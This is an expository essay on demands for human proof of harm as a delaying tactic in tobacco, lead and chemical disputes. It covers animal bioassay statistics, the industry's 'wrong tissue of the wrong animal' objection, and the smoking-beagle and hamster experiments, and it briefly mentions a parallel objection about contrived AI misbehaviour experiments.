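# Demands for proof of harm in real human populations as a delaying tactic in tobacco, lead and chemical disputes, and the comparison with AI

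## What it means to demand proof of harm in real people

During the twentieth century, companies that sold cigarettes, leaded petrol and industrial chemicals often responded to laboratory evidence against their products by arguing that tests on animals and cells did not resemble real life, and that governments should act only on proof of harm in people. Critics have long called this a delaying tactic, meaning a demand for evidence made to postpone action, whatever the evidence shows. But not everyone who made the argument had something to sell, and some who did were right about the science. Some people now make a similar objection about artificial intelligence, arguing that experiments in which AI models misbehave are too contrived to show what the models would do in ordinary use.

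Judging any of these disputes requires some knowledge of what each kind of test can show and the consequences of waiting for the most convincing kind. Researchers developed most of the methods below to study cancer.

### Four kinds of evidence

Cell and chemical tests are the quickest. A researcher applies a substance to bacteria or to cells in a dish and looks for DNA damage, or compares the molecule's structure with those of known carcinogens (substances that cause cancer). In 1983 an American expert committee judged, in the National Academies' *The Nature of Risk Assessment*, that such results can support a suspicion but rarely, if ever, justify calling a substance a carcinogen without a positive animal test. Many substances become harmful only after the body has converted them into something else, and cells in a dish may not do this. This kind of evidence has gained standing since then,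 especially when it comes from exposed people. But campaigners say companies also use cell-level explanations to dismiss harm already seen in animals, a charge Carusi (2024) describes in *Chemicals regulation and non-animal methods*.

An animal bioassay is an experiment that doses groups of animals, usually for most of their lives, and compares their rates of tumours or other harm with those of undosed animals. *Conflicting Views on Chemical Carcinogenesis* (Melnick, Thayer and Bucher, 2007) describes the usual design, which uses rats and mice, with about 50 of each sex at each dose, for two years from six weeks of age. The top dose is the most the animals can tolerate without dying early of something else. Because the experimenter controls the exposure, a difference in tumours between the groups has few explanations other than the substance. But researchers must extrapolate from animals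 to humans and from high doses to low ones, and a few inbred strains on a uniform diet do not represent the variety of human genes, ages and habits. Bioassays can also miss carcinogens. Epidemiologists had linked benzene to leukaemia while animal tests were still negative. Those early tests had too few animals, lacked controls, ended too soon and used inadequate doses; better ones later found tumours at many sites in both rats and mice.

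Controlled human exposure studies, in which volunteers take a measured dose, would remove the need to extrapolate from other species. They work for brief, reversible effects but cannot be used for slow, deadly ones. The National Academy of Sciences' *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* observed in 1983 that ethics forbids deliberate experiments on people with potentially dangerous chemicals. The cleanest human evidence is therefore missing for the most serious harms.

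That leaves epidemiology, which compares disease in exposed and unexposed people as they live. Its main measure is relative risk, the disease rate in exposed people divided by the rate in unexposed people, so a value of 1 means no difference. In the studies available to the US Surgeon General's committee on smoking in 1964, smokers died of lung cancer at 10.8 times the rate of non-smokers, and of bladder cancer at 1.9 times the rate. The committee named smoking as a cause of lung cancer in men but declined to do so for bladder cancer. *Two Surgeon General's reports on smoking and cancer* (Parascandola, Weed and Dasgupta, 2006) compared that report with its 1982 successor. For the four cancers examined, neither report made a causal claim where the pooled odds ratio, a measure similar to relative risk, was below 3. Bladder cancer was below 3 both times, and neither report said that smoking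 causes it, although it does.

This caution was reasonable because nobody assigns people to smoke or to work with solvents, so exposed and unexposed groups differ in other ways too. The International Agency for Research on Cancer, the World Health Organization's cancer agency, groups the possible errors into chance, bias and confounding in the rules for its expert panels (IARC, 2019). Bias means a flaw in how researchers choose or measure subjects. Confounding means that some other factor, such as alcohol or a second chemical, accompanies the exposure and causes the harm. Confounding is unlikely to produce a tenfold risk, but it can produce a twofold risk much more easily. As a result, careful people can go decades without accepting a real effect of moderate size as proven.

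Epidemiology nonetheless studies people at the doses they actually encounter, and the 1983 committee called well-conducted positive studies the most convincing evidence about human risk, but such evidence is scarce. At that time, scientists had definitely linked fewer than 30 agents with human cancer, while about 1,500 had been reported as carcinogenic in animals, though not all in good experiments. *Establishing environmental causes of childhood cancer* (Pasqual, Kunzmann and colleagues, 2026) reports that by October 2026 IARC had listed 135 agents as carcinogenic to humans, 98 as probably carcinogenic and 329 as possibly carcinogenic. These grades rank the strength of the evidence, not the size of the danger. IARC can base even the top grade on sufficient evidence in animals combined with strong evidence of the mechanism in humans, rather than on tumours in people.

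### The demand, and three things that resemble it

People who demand naturalistic human evidence hold that nobody should restrict an exposure until studies of people exposed in ordinary life or work show harm, whatever experiments on cells, animals or volunteers have shown. Melnick and colleagues describe the position as the view that further costs "are not warranted until adverse health effects are clearly demonstrated in humans". Anyone who says that no conceivable animal result would be enough is making this demand.

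Demanding proof of harm in real people is different from requesting replication, which means having another laboratory repeat the same experiment. If a rat study found harm, a second rat study with the same result would satisfy a request for replication.

A representativeness objection is the claim that a test differs from real conditions in a way that makes its result uninformative about them. Because the objection names the difference, a better test can answer it. In 1976 the US National Cancer Institute reported liver tumours in mice dosed with industrial-grade trichloroethylene, a solvent. Other scientists suggested that epichlorohydrin, a stabiliser in the product, had caused the tumours. A study published in 1990 used trichloroethylene without the stabiliser and found a similar response. The objection was fair, but the two reports were fourteen years apart, which shows that even an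 honest, testable objection can take a long time to settle. Melnick and colleagues conclude that health agencies should not let objections of this kind delay protective measures.

A rule about the burden of proof determines which side loses while the evidence is inconclusive. It doesn't have to require evidence of harm in people. A law could place the whole burden on the regulator and still let the regulator meet it with studies on rats.

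The opposite demand has also been made, for proof in animals when the evidence in humans was already strong. IARC writes in a history of its own rules that the ultimate proof that a chemical caused occupational cancer once had to come from reproducing the tumours in animals, and that this criterion later made it harder to recognise the hazard of tobacco.

These definitions do not refer to motive. A tobacco executive and a disinterested statistician can make the same demand, and its merits do not depend on who makes it.

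### Why the animals get such high doses

The most common objection about representativeness is that the doses are too high. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, wrote in 1996 that chemical doses in animal tests were so high that they made the results "completely misleading", and noted that critics had been raising such objections for 20 years. The doses are far higher than ordinary exposure because the tests use too few animals to detect small risks reliably at lower doses.

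Suppose that a dose gives 1 animal in 1,000 a tumour that undosed animals never get. If an experimenter gives that dose to 50 animals, the chance of seeing at least one tumour is about 5% (1 − 0.999⁵⁰). Raising that chance to 95% would take about 3,000 animals. If a higher dose raises the risk to 10%, the chance of at least one tumour among 50 animals is 99.5% (1 − 0.9⁵⁰).

| True risk per animal | Expected cases in 50 | Chance of at least one in 50 | Animals needed for a 95% chance of one |
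|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 | 99.5% | 29 |
| 1% | 0.5 | 39.5% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.05 | 4.9% | about 3,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.0005 | 0.05% | about 300,000 |

The bottom two rows mark the range of risks that, according to the National Academies chapter, often concerned regulators.

Small risks are hard to detect even in animal experiments. If none of 50 undosed animals has a tumour, five of 50 dosed animals must have one before chance becomes an unlikely explanation (a probability of 2.8%, against 5.9% for four). Real strains also get tumours without being dosed, and if 10 of the 50 controls have one, about 19 of the dosed animals must. Detecting an extra 1 in 1,000 on top of that 20% background, with an 80% chance of success, would take around two million animals in each group. The largest study on record in 1983 used 24,000 animals and was designed only to measure the dose that raised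 tumour incidence by 1%. The physicist Alvin Weinberg calculated in *Science and Trans-Science* (1972) that showing directly whether 150 millirems of radiation raises the mutation rate in mice by half of one per cent would take about 8 billion mice. He called such questions trans-scientific, because they are questions of fact that science has no practical means of answering.

A dangerous substance would almost always pass an ordinary bioassay at everyday doses. Even if none of 50 animals develops a tumour, the true risk could be as high as 5.8%. A short study at low doses can find no harm from a substance that later tests positive. Rats and mice that inhaled *p*-dichlorobenzene, a chemical used in mothballs, for 76 and 57 weeks respectively showed no carcinogenic effect, but two-year studies that put it directly into the animals' stomachs found kidney and liver tumours.

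High doses make harm easier to detect in animals, but researchers must then estimate the risk at the much lower doses people meet. Suppose 10% of animals develop tumours at 100 times the human dose. If risk is proportional to dose, the risk at the human dose is 1 in 1,000. If risk is proportional to the square of the dose, it is 1 in 100,000. If people's exposure is below a threshold under which the substance does no harm, the risk is zero. Researchers cannot tell from the experiment which of these is true. The 1983 committee plotted five such curves from one set of mouse data, and the curves diverged widely at the low doses that matter to regulators.

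Assessors therefore have to assume how risk changes with dose. They generally take a cautious estimate of the dose that gives 10% of animals tumours, then draw a straight line from there to zero unless the evidence supports a curve (Gold, 2003). They must also assume that the body handles large and small doses in the same way. The National Research Council's *Issues in Risk Assessment* (1993) notes that it may not, because different enzymes can dominate at different doses. A high dose may overwhelm the body's defences and cause tumours that a low dose would not. Or it may saturate the enzymes that turn a substance into its harmful form, in which case the straight line underestimates the risk at low doses.

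The assessor then converts the mouse dose to a human dose. Scaling by body weight and scaling by body surface give results that differ by a factor of about thirteen for a 30-gram mouse and a 70-kilogram human, and the committee found no established scientific basis for preferring either method. Finally, the assessor assumes that the mode of action, the chain of biological steps by which the substance causes harm, also operates in people. Critics can legitimately object to each of these assumptions.

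### Why proof in people comes late

Human evidence avoids most of those assumptions, but people have to be exposed first. Disease then appears only after a latency period, which for cancer is sometimes more than 20 years, according to IARC's rules. Under those rules, latency periods much shorter than about 30 years cannot provide evidence that a substance is harmless. A company that accurately reports 15 years of healthy workers may therefore have shown almost nothing about whether a substance causes cancer.

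Even after cases appear, they may go unnoticed. Suppose an exposure gives cancer to 1 person in 1,000. If that cancer normally affects one person in a million, the relative risk is about 1,000, and a single alert doctor may notice. If it normally affects 200 people in 1,000, the same number of victims raises the total to 201, and the relative risk is only 1.005. Diethylstilbestrol, a drug given to pregnant women, was closer to the first example. It caused a vaginal and cervical cancer in their daughters that was very rare at that age, and Pasqual and colleagues note that this rarity strengthened the evidence for a causal link.

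Radiation research shows how many people a study may need to detect a small risk. Detecting a 5% relative excess of all cancers takes two perfectly matched populations of 100,000 people, according to a figure that *Importance of Engaging in Dialogue with the Population After a Nuclear Accident* adapts from a United Nations report. *Health Risk and Biological Effects of Cardiac Ionising Imaging* cites an estimate that a study would need more than 5 million people for doses of 10 millisieverts or less (an abdominal CT scan delivers about 10). Increasing the sample size also does not remove confounding.

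A study's findings also depend on who is in it. Acrylamide and 1,3-butadiene, two industrial chemicals, cause mammary tumours in rodents, but studies of exposed workers have reported no link with breast cancer. Melnick and colleagues point out that the workforces studied included hardly any women.

### The argument for waiting and the argument against it

In its most defensible form, the case for waiting runs as follows.

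1. Restricting a useful substance imposes real costs, and they begin at once.
2. Cell tests and bioassays differ from human exposure in species and dose, and those tests alone often cannot show whether the difference matters.
3. A positive result in them therefore does not make harm to people at ordinary doses likely enough to justify the costs.
4. If the substance does harm people at ordinary doses, studies of exposed people will show it.
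5. They will show it soon enough that the harm done in the meantime is smaller than the cost of restricting substances that turn out to be safe.
6. So action should wait for evidence from exposed people.

The case against waiting starts from the animal record.

1. Most known human carcinogens that scientists have tested adequately in animals cause cancer there too, so a positive bioassay raises the probability of harm to people.
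2. Evidence of a slow disease in people cannot exist until many of them have been exposed for years, often decades.
3. Human studies can miss a small excess of a common disease, so their silence does not show safety.
4. A government can lift a needless restriction, but it cannot undo a cancer.
5. For some substances, then, the expected harm of waiting exceeds the cost of acting early.
6. For those substances, action should not wait for evidence from exposed people.

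The argument for waiting implies that action will follow once the human evidence comes in. A speaker who then asks for something further is making a new argument, which needs its own defence. Reviewers of the smoking evidence faced such a demand in 1959. Parascandola and colleagues quote their reply that a doctrine of refusing to assess what was known until the last possible piece of evidence was in "would be a novel one for science".

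The other side's premise about animal tests is weaker than it first looks. Human carcinogens usually test positive in animals, but this doesn't tell us how often harmless substances do too. IARC acknowledges in its rules that the pattern cannot establish that every animal carcinogen also causes cancer in humans. Suppose, for illustration, that one chemical in ten causes cancer in people and that bioassays detect nine in ten of those. If bioassays also flag one in ten of the harmless chemicals, a chemical that tests positive has a one in two chance of causing cancer in people. If they flag half of the harmless ones, the chance drops to one in six.

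A one-in-six chance of harm may still be enough to justify acting early. Early restriction is worthwhile when the probability of harm, multiplied by the harm that would build up during the wait, exceeds the cost of restriction over the same period. At one in six, the potential harm has to be more than six times the cost. Long latency and wide exposure increase the potential harm, and a cheap substitute lowers the cost, so somebody could accept every criticism of the rat studies and still reasonably refuse to wait for proof in people.

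## The objection that animals are not people: cigarette experiments from 1953 to the 1970s

In 1953 Ernst Wynder, Evarts Graham and Adele Croninger published an experiment in which tar from cigarettes gave mice skin cancer. They used a machine to smoke the cigarettes, mixed the collected tar with acetone and painted it on the animals' backs three times a week. Of the 81 mice, 59% developed benign growths called papillomas and 44.4% (36 mice) developed cancers, according to Becker Medical Library's *The Great American Smokeout*.

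TIME's *Medicine* column quoted Graham, a famous surgeon, as saying the experiments had proved "beyond any doubt" that something in cigarette smoke can produce cancer. That was a fair claim about tar on mouse skin, but the experiments left open whether inhaled smoke causes lung cancer in people, and the industry pressed that question at once. In January 1954 American cigarette companies published a newspaper advertisement, *A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers*. They acknowledged that reputable doctors had run the mouse experiments, wrote that cancer researchers did not regard the results as conclusive, and promised to pay for research.

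This was defensible at the time, because nobody else had yet confirmed the result. Hamer and Woodhouse of the University of Birmingham found no carcinogenic effect when they painted mice with tar from British cigarettes, as reported in *Biological Tests for Carcinogenic Action of Tar from Cigarette Smoke* (1956). They published a limited series of tests quickly because all the positive evidence had come from one group in one country.

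Other laboratories soon confirmed the result. *Incomplete Carcinogens in Cigarette Smoke Condensate* (Roe, Salaman and Cohen, 1959) listed three further groups that had produced tumours in the same way. A fourth researcher, Passey, had also seen tumours, but in mice whose skin ulcerated even without treatment, which made the result hard to interpret. Some laboratories still produced no tumours, and the US Surgeon General's committee suggested in 1964 that differences in how they prepared the tar might be one reason.

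### Hockett's five wrongs

After other laboratories had repeated the experiment, the industry could still argue that it was the wrong experiment. Robert Hockett, associate scientific director of the Council for Tobacco Research, which the American companies funded, made the best-known version of this argument. He said mouse painting used the wrong material, in the wrong form and the wrong concentration, and applied it "to the wrong tissue of the wrong animal".

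The SourceWatch entry *Hockett dictum*, from a wiki whose contributors are hostile to the industry, traces the phrase through company documents. In November 1960 Hockett told a county medical society that the tests used the wrong tissue of the wrong animal, at a dose "astronomically greater" than any smoker's. The Tobacco Institute, the industry's trade group, printed all five wrongs in a 1964 booklet, *The Cigarette Controversy*, without naming Hockett. In March 1970 a marketing supervisor at the cigarette company Brown & Williamson repeated them in a speech and credited him.

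All five differences are real. Whether any of them undermines the mouse result depends on further facts, most of which researchers could investigate.

The researchers painted the mice with stored tar, whereas smokers inhale fresh smoke. The results could overstate the danger if storage created carcinogens that fresh smoke lacks, but storage might also destroy some carcinogens, in which case the results could understate it.

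The form of exposure differed because a smoker breathes in droplets and gases mixed with air, while the mouse had a solution on its skin. This would matter if the lungs cleared away most of what landed in them. Unlike skin, airways produce mucus and have tiny moving hairs called cilia, which carry the mucus upwards along with whatever it has trapped.

Hockett's objection to the concentration had some merit. In *Experimental Production of Cancer with Cigarette Tar* (1956), Wynder, Lupberger and Grener reported applying an average of 65 milligrams of tar per painting, or about 10 grams a year. Someone smoking 20 unfiltered British cigarettes of the 1960s a day, at 21.5 milligrams of tar each, would take in up to 157 grams a year. For a 30-gram mouse and a 70-kilogram person, the mouse's yearly dose per kilogram is about 150 times the smoker's. Over 15 months of painting and 40 years of smoking,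 however, the ratio falls to about five. Body weight is also a poor basis for comparison because tar acts where it lands. All of the mouse's tar landed on one strip of skin, so "astronomically" may be fair for that strip. The high dose would undermine the result if smokers' exposure lay below a threshold, or if the tar injured the skin so badly that the injury itself caused the tumours.

The choice of tissue would matter if skin reacted to tar differently from the lining of the airways. Wynder and Hoffmann (1970), in *The Epidermis and the Respiratory Tract as Bioassay Systems in Tobacco Carcinogenesis*, defended the use of skin on biological grounds. In smokers, the lining of the bronchi (the large airways of the lung) changes from its normal ciliated type to a squamous type, made of flat layered cells, before it turns cancerous, and skin is already squamous. They also favored skin because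 it is easy to reach and allows tests on large numbers of animals.

The complaint about the choice of animal was the weakest of the five. It would matter if mice turned tar into something harmful and people did not, but tar also caused cancer on the skin of rabbits. Human skin was evidently not immune to carcinogenic hydrocarbons either. The 1964 committee pointed out that workers exposed to soot, coal tar, pitch and mineral oils got skin cancer, and that tobacco smoke contained some of the same carcinogenic hydrocarbons as those materials.

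In that phrase, Hockett didn't specify how many of the five an experimenter would have to correct before the result counted, so critics could still object to the other two after someone had corrected three.

### Fresh tar, and a company that kept painting mice

The British companies did investigate the first complaint, at their jointly owned laboratory in Harrogate. *Carcinogenic action of cigarette smoke condensate on mouse skin* (Day, 1967) reports an experiment there on about 8,000 mice, which compared tar applied within about a day of collection with tar dried and stored for at least a month. Treated mice received doses of 25, 50 or 100 milligrams three times a week, and control mice received acetone alone or nothing.

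The fresh tar was, if anything, more potent than the stored tar. Judged by how soon tumours appeared, it was roughly one and a half times as active, though the margin of error was wide and there was little difference at the top dose. Day concluded that storage had not created the main carcinogens. Tumours also became more common with each increase in dose. Day's figures, adjusted for deaths from other causes, work out to benign or malignant tumours in about 12% of the mice on the lowest dose of fresh tar after two years, against about 1% of the controls. That dose was still far above a smoker's per kilogram, so the experiment did not rule out a safe threshold, but it did show that the effect was not limited to the highest dose.

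In 1967 Day, who worked at a Harrogate laboratory funded by cigarette manufacturers, wrote in the *British Journal of Cancer* that cigarette smoke condensate "undoubtedly has the property of a complete carcinogen" in laboratory animals, meaning that it can cause cancer without help from another substance. Davies and Whitehead (1970), from the same laboratory, wrote in *A Study of the Effects of Altering the Tar/Nicotine Ratio* that the dose-response relationship in mice was consistent with the evidence from human smokers.

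Testing smoke itself proved much harder than testing tar, which had caused cancer when painted on mouse skin. Wynder and Hoffmann blew fresh smoke from two cigarettes directly onto mouse skin three times a week. Each exposure contained about 52 milligrams of particles, not much less than the weight of tar in the earlier paintings, but after 18 months no mouse had a skin tumour. They attributed this to the difficulty of delivering an adequate dose and the irritation caused by the compressed smoke. They may have been right, but this result supports Hockett more than any other in the series.

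Meanwhile British American Tobacco (BAT), of which Brown & Williamson was an affiliate, relied on mouse painting for its own research. Its programme, Project Janus, ran for 15 years from 1965, according to SourceWatch. Graham Read, a BAT research executive, testified for the defence in a US government lawsuit against the industry. In the *Written Direct Examination of Graham Read*, he counted 16 main Janus projects at the Battelle laboratories in Frankfurt, where scientists painted mice with tar from cigarettes of different designs to see which were likely to be less harmful. He testified that BAT had worked from the start on the hypothesis that smoking was an important factor in lung cancer.

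Read also testified that researchers had recognised the limits of the test from the beginning. Condensate is only part of smoke and is much more concentrated, and skin lacks the lung's defences. BAT's scientists therefore accepted most of Hockett's list and still thought the test worth 15 years of work. These positions are compatible, because a test can be too crude to prove that a product harms people and still help in choosing between two versions of it. But running Janus for that purpose made sense only on the assumption that fewer tumours in mice probably meant less harm to smokers.

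In a public document from about 1980, however, BAT stated that nobody had shown the results of such tests to be relevant to human health. SourceWatch quotes the company's reasons, which closely followed Hockett's list: the tests used the wrong substance, amount, tissue, route and animal. BAT did have some good scientific reasons to doubt that the mice could identify a safer cigarette, but that is a narrower question than whether the tests were relevant to people. Read described how burley tobacco scored relatively low in mouse painting and high in the Ames test, which looks for genetic damage in bacteria, so the two methods ranked the same tobaccos differently. The Harrogate scientists had also struggled to find out which chemicals were responsible. By 1970 they were testing fractions as small as 0.2% of the tar by weight, and each still contained many substances.

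### Animals that breathed smoke

Making animals inhale smoke was the obvious way to answer several of the complaints at once, but it was difficult. In *Experimental Cigarette Smoking by Domestic Fowls* (1955), P. R. Peacock, a cancer researcher at a Glasgow hospital, observed that mice in a smoke-filled box "resemble non-smokers in a smoking compartment rather than smokers". The mice cannot take fresh breaths between puffs as a smoker does, and they lick off the smoke products that settle on their fur.

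Peacock offered three criteria for a realistic test. The smoke should reach the lung without crossing open air, where it cools and some of its contents settle out. The animal should breathe fairly clean air between puffs. And the smoke should travel about 12 inches from cigarette to lung, as it does in a person.

Peacock then tried to meet these objections by using chickens. Birds have air sacs connected to their lungs, and a syringe could push smoke into a sac so that it passed through the lung and came out of the beak. The bird received a 15-millilitre puff every five breaths, for fifty breaths. When Peacock wrote, four birds had been smoking half a cigarette every other day for three months without obvious harm, and the experiment would probably need several more years. To get the smoking right, Peacock had chosen an animal even less like a person than a mouse, and conceded that a bird's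 lung is built very differently from a mammal's.

This is the most useful form of the representativeness objection. Peacock wanted to test whether smoke causes cancer, said in advance what a good test would look like, and built one. A company could have quoted the same paper as a reason to ignore smoke-box experiments, although those experiments had so far produced little evidence that a company would want to dismiss.

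By 1964, according to the Surgeon General's committee, the few attempts to cause lung cancer by exposing animals' lungs or airways to tobacco extracts, smoke or tar had all failed. The committee cautioned that a substance that fails to cause cancer in one test may cause it in another species, or in the same species under other conditions, and that a positive result in one species does not prove that another is vulnerable. It treated animal tests as supporting evidence. In *Summaries and Conclusions* (1964), the committee called animal, clinical and population evidence all essential to a judgment about cause, and it named smoking as a cause of lung cancer in men even though the animal experiments had failed.

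Wynder and Hoffmann later explained why few of the rodents had developed cancer. Laboratory rodents breathe only through their noses, which filter smoke much better than a smoker's mouth, and mucus carries off much of what gets past. Experimenters couldn't make up for this with more smoke, because it would poison the animals before it caused cancer. Measurements of nicotine in the lungs, a rough guide to tar, suggested that the tar dose was far below the level likely to cause cancer. Even benzo(a)pyrene, a strong carcinogen, caused cancer in the bronchi only when researchers used large amounts together with something that got it past the lung's defences, such as iron dust. The failure to produce cancer under those conditions is therefore very weak evidence about smokers.

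SourceWatch's *Mouse skin painting* alleges, without citing a document, that tobacco companies favoured rodents in inhalation studies because they expected them to find nothing. Read's account suggests the opposite, at least for BAT, which wanted an inhalation test that could distinguish one cigarette from another and so needed the animals to get tumours. The company opened its own inhalation laboratory in 1974 and ran one long pilot study, but failed to show that fresh smoke caused cancer. Read called this a significant blow to the scientific programme. He was a defence witness, but he had worked in that laboratory from 1976.

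In public, the industry treated the negative results as a gap in the case against cigarettes. According to TIME's *Medicine* column in 1970, the industry argued that since nobody had given an animal human-type lung cancer by making it smoke, there was no evidence that smoking caused lung cancer. This demand for proof in animals was hard to reconcile with the claim that animals were the wrong subjects.

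### The smoking beagles

On 6 February 1970 the *New York Times* reported on its front page that 12 of 86 beagles taught to smoke had developed lung cancer. Oscar Auerbach and Cuyler Hammond had run the experiment with money from the American Cancer Society. They cut an opening in each dog's windpipe and inserted a tube through which the animal inhaled fresh cigarette smoke. Some dogs smoked half as many cigarettes as others, and some smoked filtered cigarettes that delivered about half as much particulate matter. Wynder and Hoffmann reported that smoking fewer cigarettes and smoking filtered ones reduced the cancer-causing effect by a similar amount.

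This answered more of Hockett's list than any earlier experiment. The dogs inhaled fresh whole smoke, and the tumours were in the lung. Critics could still object to the dose and the animal, and now to the surgery as well. Wynder and Hoffmann noted that smoke entering through the tube bypassed the nose, mouth and throat, which would have filtered some of it out in a smoker. Some dogs died early from emphysema or clots. Wynder and Hoffmann still thought the method was highly relevant to what fresh smoke does to lungs, and one of the most promising available.

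According to SourceWatch's *Oscar Auerbach*, the Tobacco Institute replied that it was "impossible" to draw conclusions from dogs under such "stressful" laboratory conditions. But control dogs that had the same operation and did not smoke showed no cancerous or pre-cancerous changes. If surgery and stress had caused the tumours, the controls should have had some as well.

The industry soon shifted its attack from the science to the paper's publication. The *New England Journal of Medicine* had returned the paper because the researchers broke its rule against publicised results by announcing their findings at a press conference. According to a chronology in the magazine *Mother Jones*, cigarette companies used this procedural rejection in a media campaign against the study, which another journal later published. The Tobacco Institute's president said the work might be "one of the great scientific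 hoaxes of our time". *Smoking dogs* (Bazell, 1970), published in the journal *Science* that October, covered the Institute's attempt to discount the results. In early 1971 Joseph Cullman, the head of Philip Morris, falsely claimed on television that criticism had forced the researchers to back away from their central finding.

Gallaher, a British tobacco company, had privately reached a very different view. On 3 April 1970 its head of research, who had seen the beagle work at first hand, sent the managing director a confidential memo about it. *Auerbach/Hammond Beagle Experiment* (1970) went through the work's weaknesses carefully. Surgery was undesirable because it injured the animals and could introduce infection near the tissue under test. A second group, at Battelle's laboratory in the north-western United States, had avoided it by training beagles to inhale from a mask. But the control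 dogs had tolerated the tubes without any sign of cancer, so the head of research did not think the surgery explained the result.

The manager then considered whether beagles were unlike people. They might be unusually sensitive, since nearly every dog that smoked had suffered serious irritation, pre-cancerous changes or cancer, whereas only about one in ten heavy smokers gets lung cancer. The manager answered in the memo that the dogs had received a much larger dose, and that smoke entering below the mouth had lost none of its constituents on the way. The dog's anatomy was also fairly close to ours, and its tumours were of the type found in heavy smokers.

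The manager concluded that the work proved "beyond reasonable doubt" that fresh smoke causes cancer in dogs' lungs. The manager thought it was therefore "highly likely" to do so in human lungs, though nobody could be certain that a result in one species would hold in the other. In the final paragraph, the manager wrote more bluntly that the experiment proves "beyond all reasonable doubt the causation of lung cancer by smoke", without specifying dogs or humans. People usually quote that sentence, but the earlier one better reflects what the manager thought the experiment had shown. Even the earlier conclusion is far from calling the study a hoax. What the memo proves about a company's good faith is a separate question, since one manager at Gallaher was not speaking for the American Tobacco Institute.

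In March 1970, a month after the beagle announcement, R.J. Reynolds closed its biological research division in Winston-Salem, North Carolina. The Los Angeles Times' *Scientist Says Reynolds Feared Test Results* reported the testimony that Joseph Bumgarner, a former member of the division, gave in a Texas lawsuit more than 25 years later. The division had been forcing mice, rats and rabbits to inhale smoke through tubes in their noses or throats to find out whether smoking caused emphysema, a disease that destroys the lung's air sacs. Tissue from one animal showed "a diffuse, marked emphysema throughout the lungs", according to an internal document that a lawyer had Bumgarner read aloud. Then, without warning, the company made Bumgarner and 25 colleagues hand their notebooks to the legal department and dismissed them.

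Bumgarner strongly suspected that Reynolds feared a court could subpoena the work. A company lawyer replied that most of the division's research had served Reynolds's non-tobacco businesses, that Reynolds had sold one of these and dropped a planned acquisition, and that the emphysema work had produced no major breakthrough. The handover of notebooks to lawyers fits Bumgarner's explanation better than it fits a routine reorganisation, but he was inferring the motive. Whatever the motive, Reynolds stopped a programme in which animals inhaled smoke while the industry was complaining that other researchers had not exposed their animals to smoke realistically.

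### Hamsters

Using hamsters avoided the surgery performed on the beagles, and the first hamster results came just before the beagle announcement. In June 1969 Walter Dontenwill reported that hamsters breathing cigarette smoke had developed pre-cancerous growths in the larynx, or voice box, but no significant changes in the bronchi. Wynder and Hoffmann suggested that the larynx was more affected because tar may stay there longer. A laboratory animal's larynx lacks the ciliated lining that sweeps particles out of the airways below.

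According to IARC, experimenters later produced outright cancers in the hamster larynx, and repeated studies confirmed the finding. The animals still inhaled reluctantly. Experimenters usually dilute a two-second puff with air, force it into the chamber and then flush the chamber out, and the animals try to avoid the smoke. But these hamsters breathed whole smoke with no tube in the throat, and got cancer in an organ where smoking also causes it in people. In the studies behind the 1964 report, cigarette smokers died of cancer of the larynx at 5.4 times the rate of non-smokers. Anyone who wanted to see lung cancer could still object that these cancers were in a different tissue.

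The hamster work of Freddy Homburger, another researcher, is harder to assess. A confidential report from May 1970, found in Reynolds' files, described an experiment in which Homburger blew smoke onto the skin of mice and saw no tumours. The report acknowledged that he was still using the "wrong tissue of the wrong animal", but it valued the more natural form of the smoke and favoured extending the work to hamsters. People in the industry were using Hockett's phrase among themselves to identify ways to improve an experiment. SourceWatch adds that Homburger later found cancer in hamsters that inhaled smoke, and published despite threats from the industry, though it cites no source for the threats.

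The table compares the main experiments on four of Hockett's five points. The fifth, concentration, cannot be given as a single figure because the dose that reached the tissue depended on how the smoke got there.

| Experiment | Material | Form | Tissue and animal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wynder, Graham and Croninger, 1953 | Tar | Painted in acetone | Mouse skin | Cancer in 36 of 81 |
| Day, 1967 | Tar about a day old | Painted in acetone | Mouse skin | Tumours, increasing with dose |
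| Wynder and Hoffmann, 1970 | Fresh smoke | Blown onto the skin | Mouse skin | No tumours at 18 months |
| Early inhalation studies | Diluted smoke | Breathed through the nose | Rodent lungs | No established lung cancers of the human type |
| Auerbach and Hammond, 1970 | Fresh smoke | Inhaled through a tube in the windpipe | Dog lungs | Lung cancer reported in 12 of 86 |
| Dontenwill and later studies | Diluted smoke | Breathed through the nose | Hamster larynx | Pre-cancerous growths, then cancers |

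No experiment on the list gave an animal lung cancer by having it smoke the way a person does. By 1970, some of the scientists most committed to animal work no longer thought such a result was necessary to establish the case against cigarettes. Wynder and Hoffmann wrote that evidence that a particular agent increases cancer risk in man "has to be obtained from man himself". That statement resembles the Tobacco Institute's objection, but Wynder and Hoffmann believed that human studies had already provided the evidence for cigarettes, and they wanted animal experiments to identify which parts of the smoke did the damage. In 1982 the US Surgeon General's report recommended giving only limited priority to further attempts to induce lung cancer in animals, because rats, hamsters and baboons do not inhale as deeply as smokers and the evidence from smokers was already compelling.

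## When human studies were dismissed as mere statistics

In 1950, Wynder and Graham, along with several other groups, linked smoking with lung cancer by comparing hospital patients. This strong human evidence against cigarettes came three years before the mouse results. The companies therefore could not say they were waiting for studies of people, and instead questioned whether statistics could show a cause at all.

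### The evidence from smokers

Five studies published in 1950 found a strong association between smoking and lung cancer (Alberg, Shopland and Cummings, 2014, *The 2014 Surgeon General's Report*). All five used the case-control method, which compares the past habits of people who have a disease with those of similar people who don't. Wynder and Graham found that 1.3% of 605 men with lung cancer were non-smokers, compared with 14.6% of other male patients. About half the men with lung cancer smoked more than 20 cigarettes a day, compared with 19% of the others.

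In Britain, recorded deaths from lung cancer rose from 612 in 1922 to 9,287 in 1947. Richard Doll at first suspected that the tarring of roads was the cause. For *Smoking and Carcinoma of the Lung* (Doll and Hill, 1950), interviewers questioned 709 lung cancer patients in London hospitals and paired each with a patient of the same sex and age group who did not have cancer. Only 2 of the 649 men with lung cancer had never smoked regularly, compared with 27 of the 649 men without it, an odds ratio of about 14. Among the men who smoked, 26% of those with lung cancer had smoked at least 25 cigarettes a day, compared with 13.5% of the others.

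Case-control studies depend on memory and a fair comparison group. Doll and Hill re-interviewed 50 of the comparison patients at least six months later and found their answers imprecise, but good enough to reveal large differences between groups. A sceptic could still suspect that people with lung cancer remember their smoking differently.

Cohort studies remove that problem. Researchers first record the habits of a large group, then track deaths and their causes. Doll and Hill followed British doctors, Cuyler Hammond and Daniel Horn ran a study for the American Cancer Society, and others followed American veterans. By 1964 the US Surgeon General's committee had seven cohorts with a total of 1,833 lung cancer deaths. Pooling them gave the relative risk of 10.8, with individual cohorts ranging from 4.9 to 20.2.

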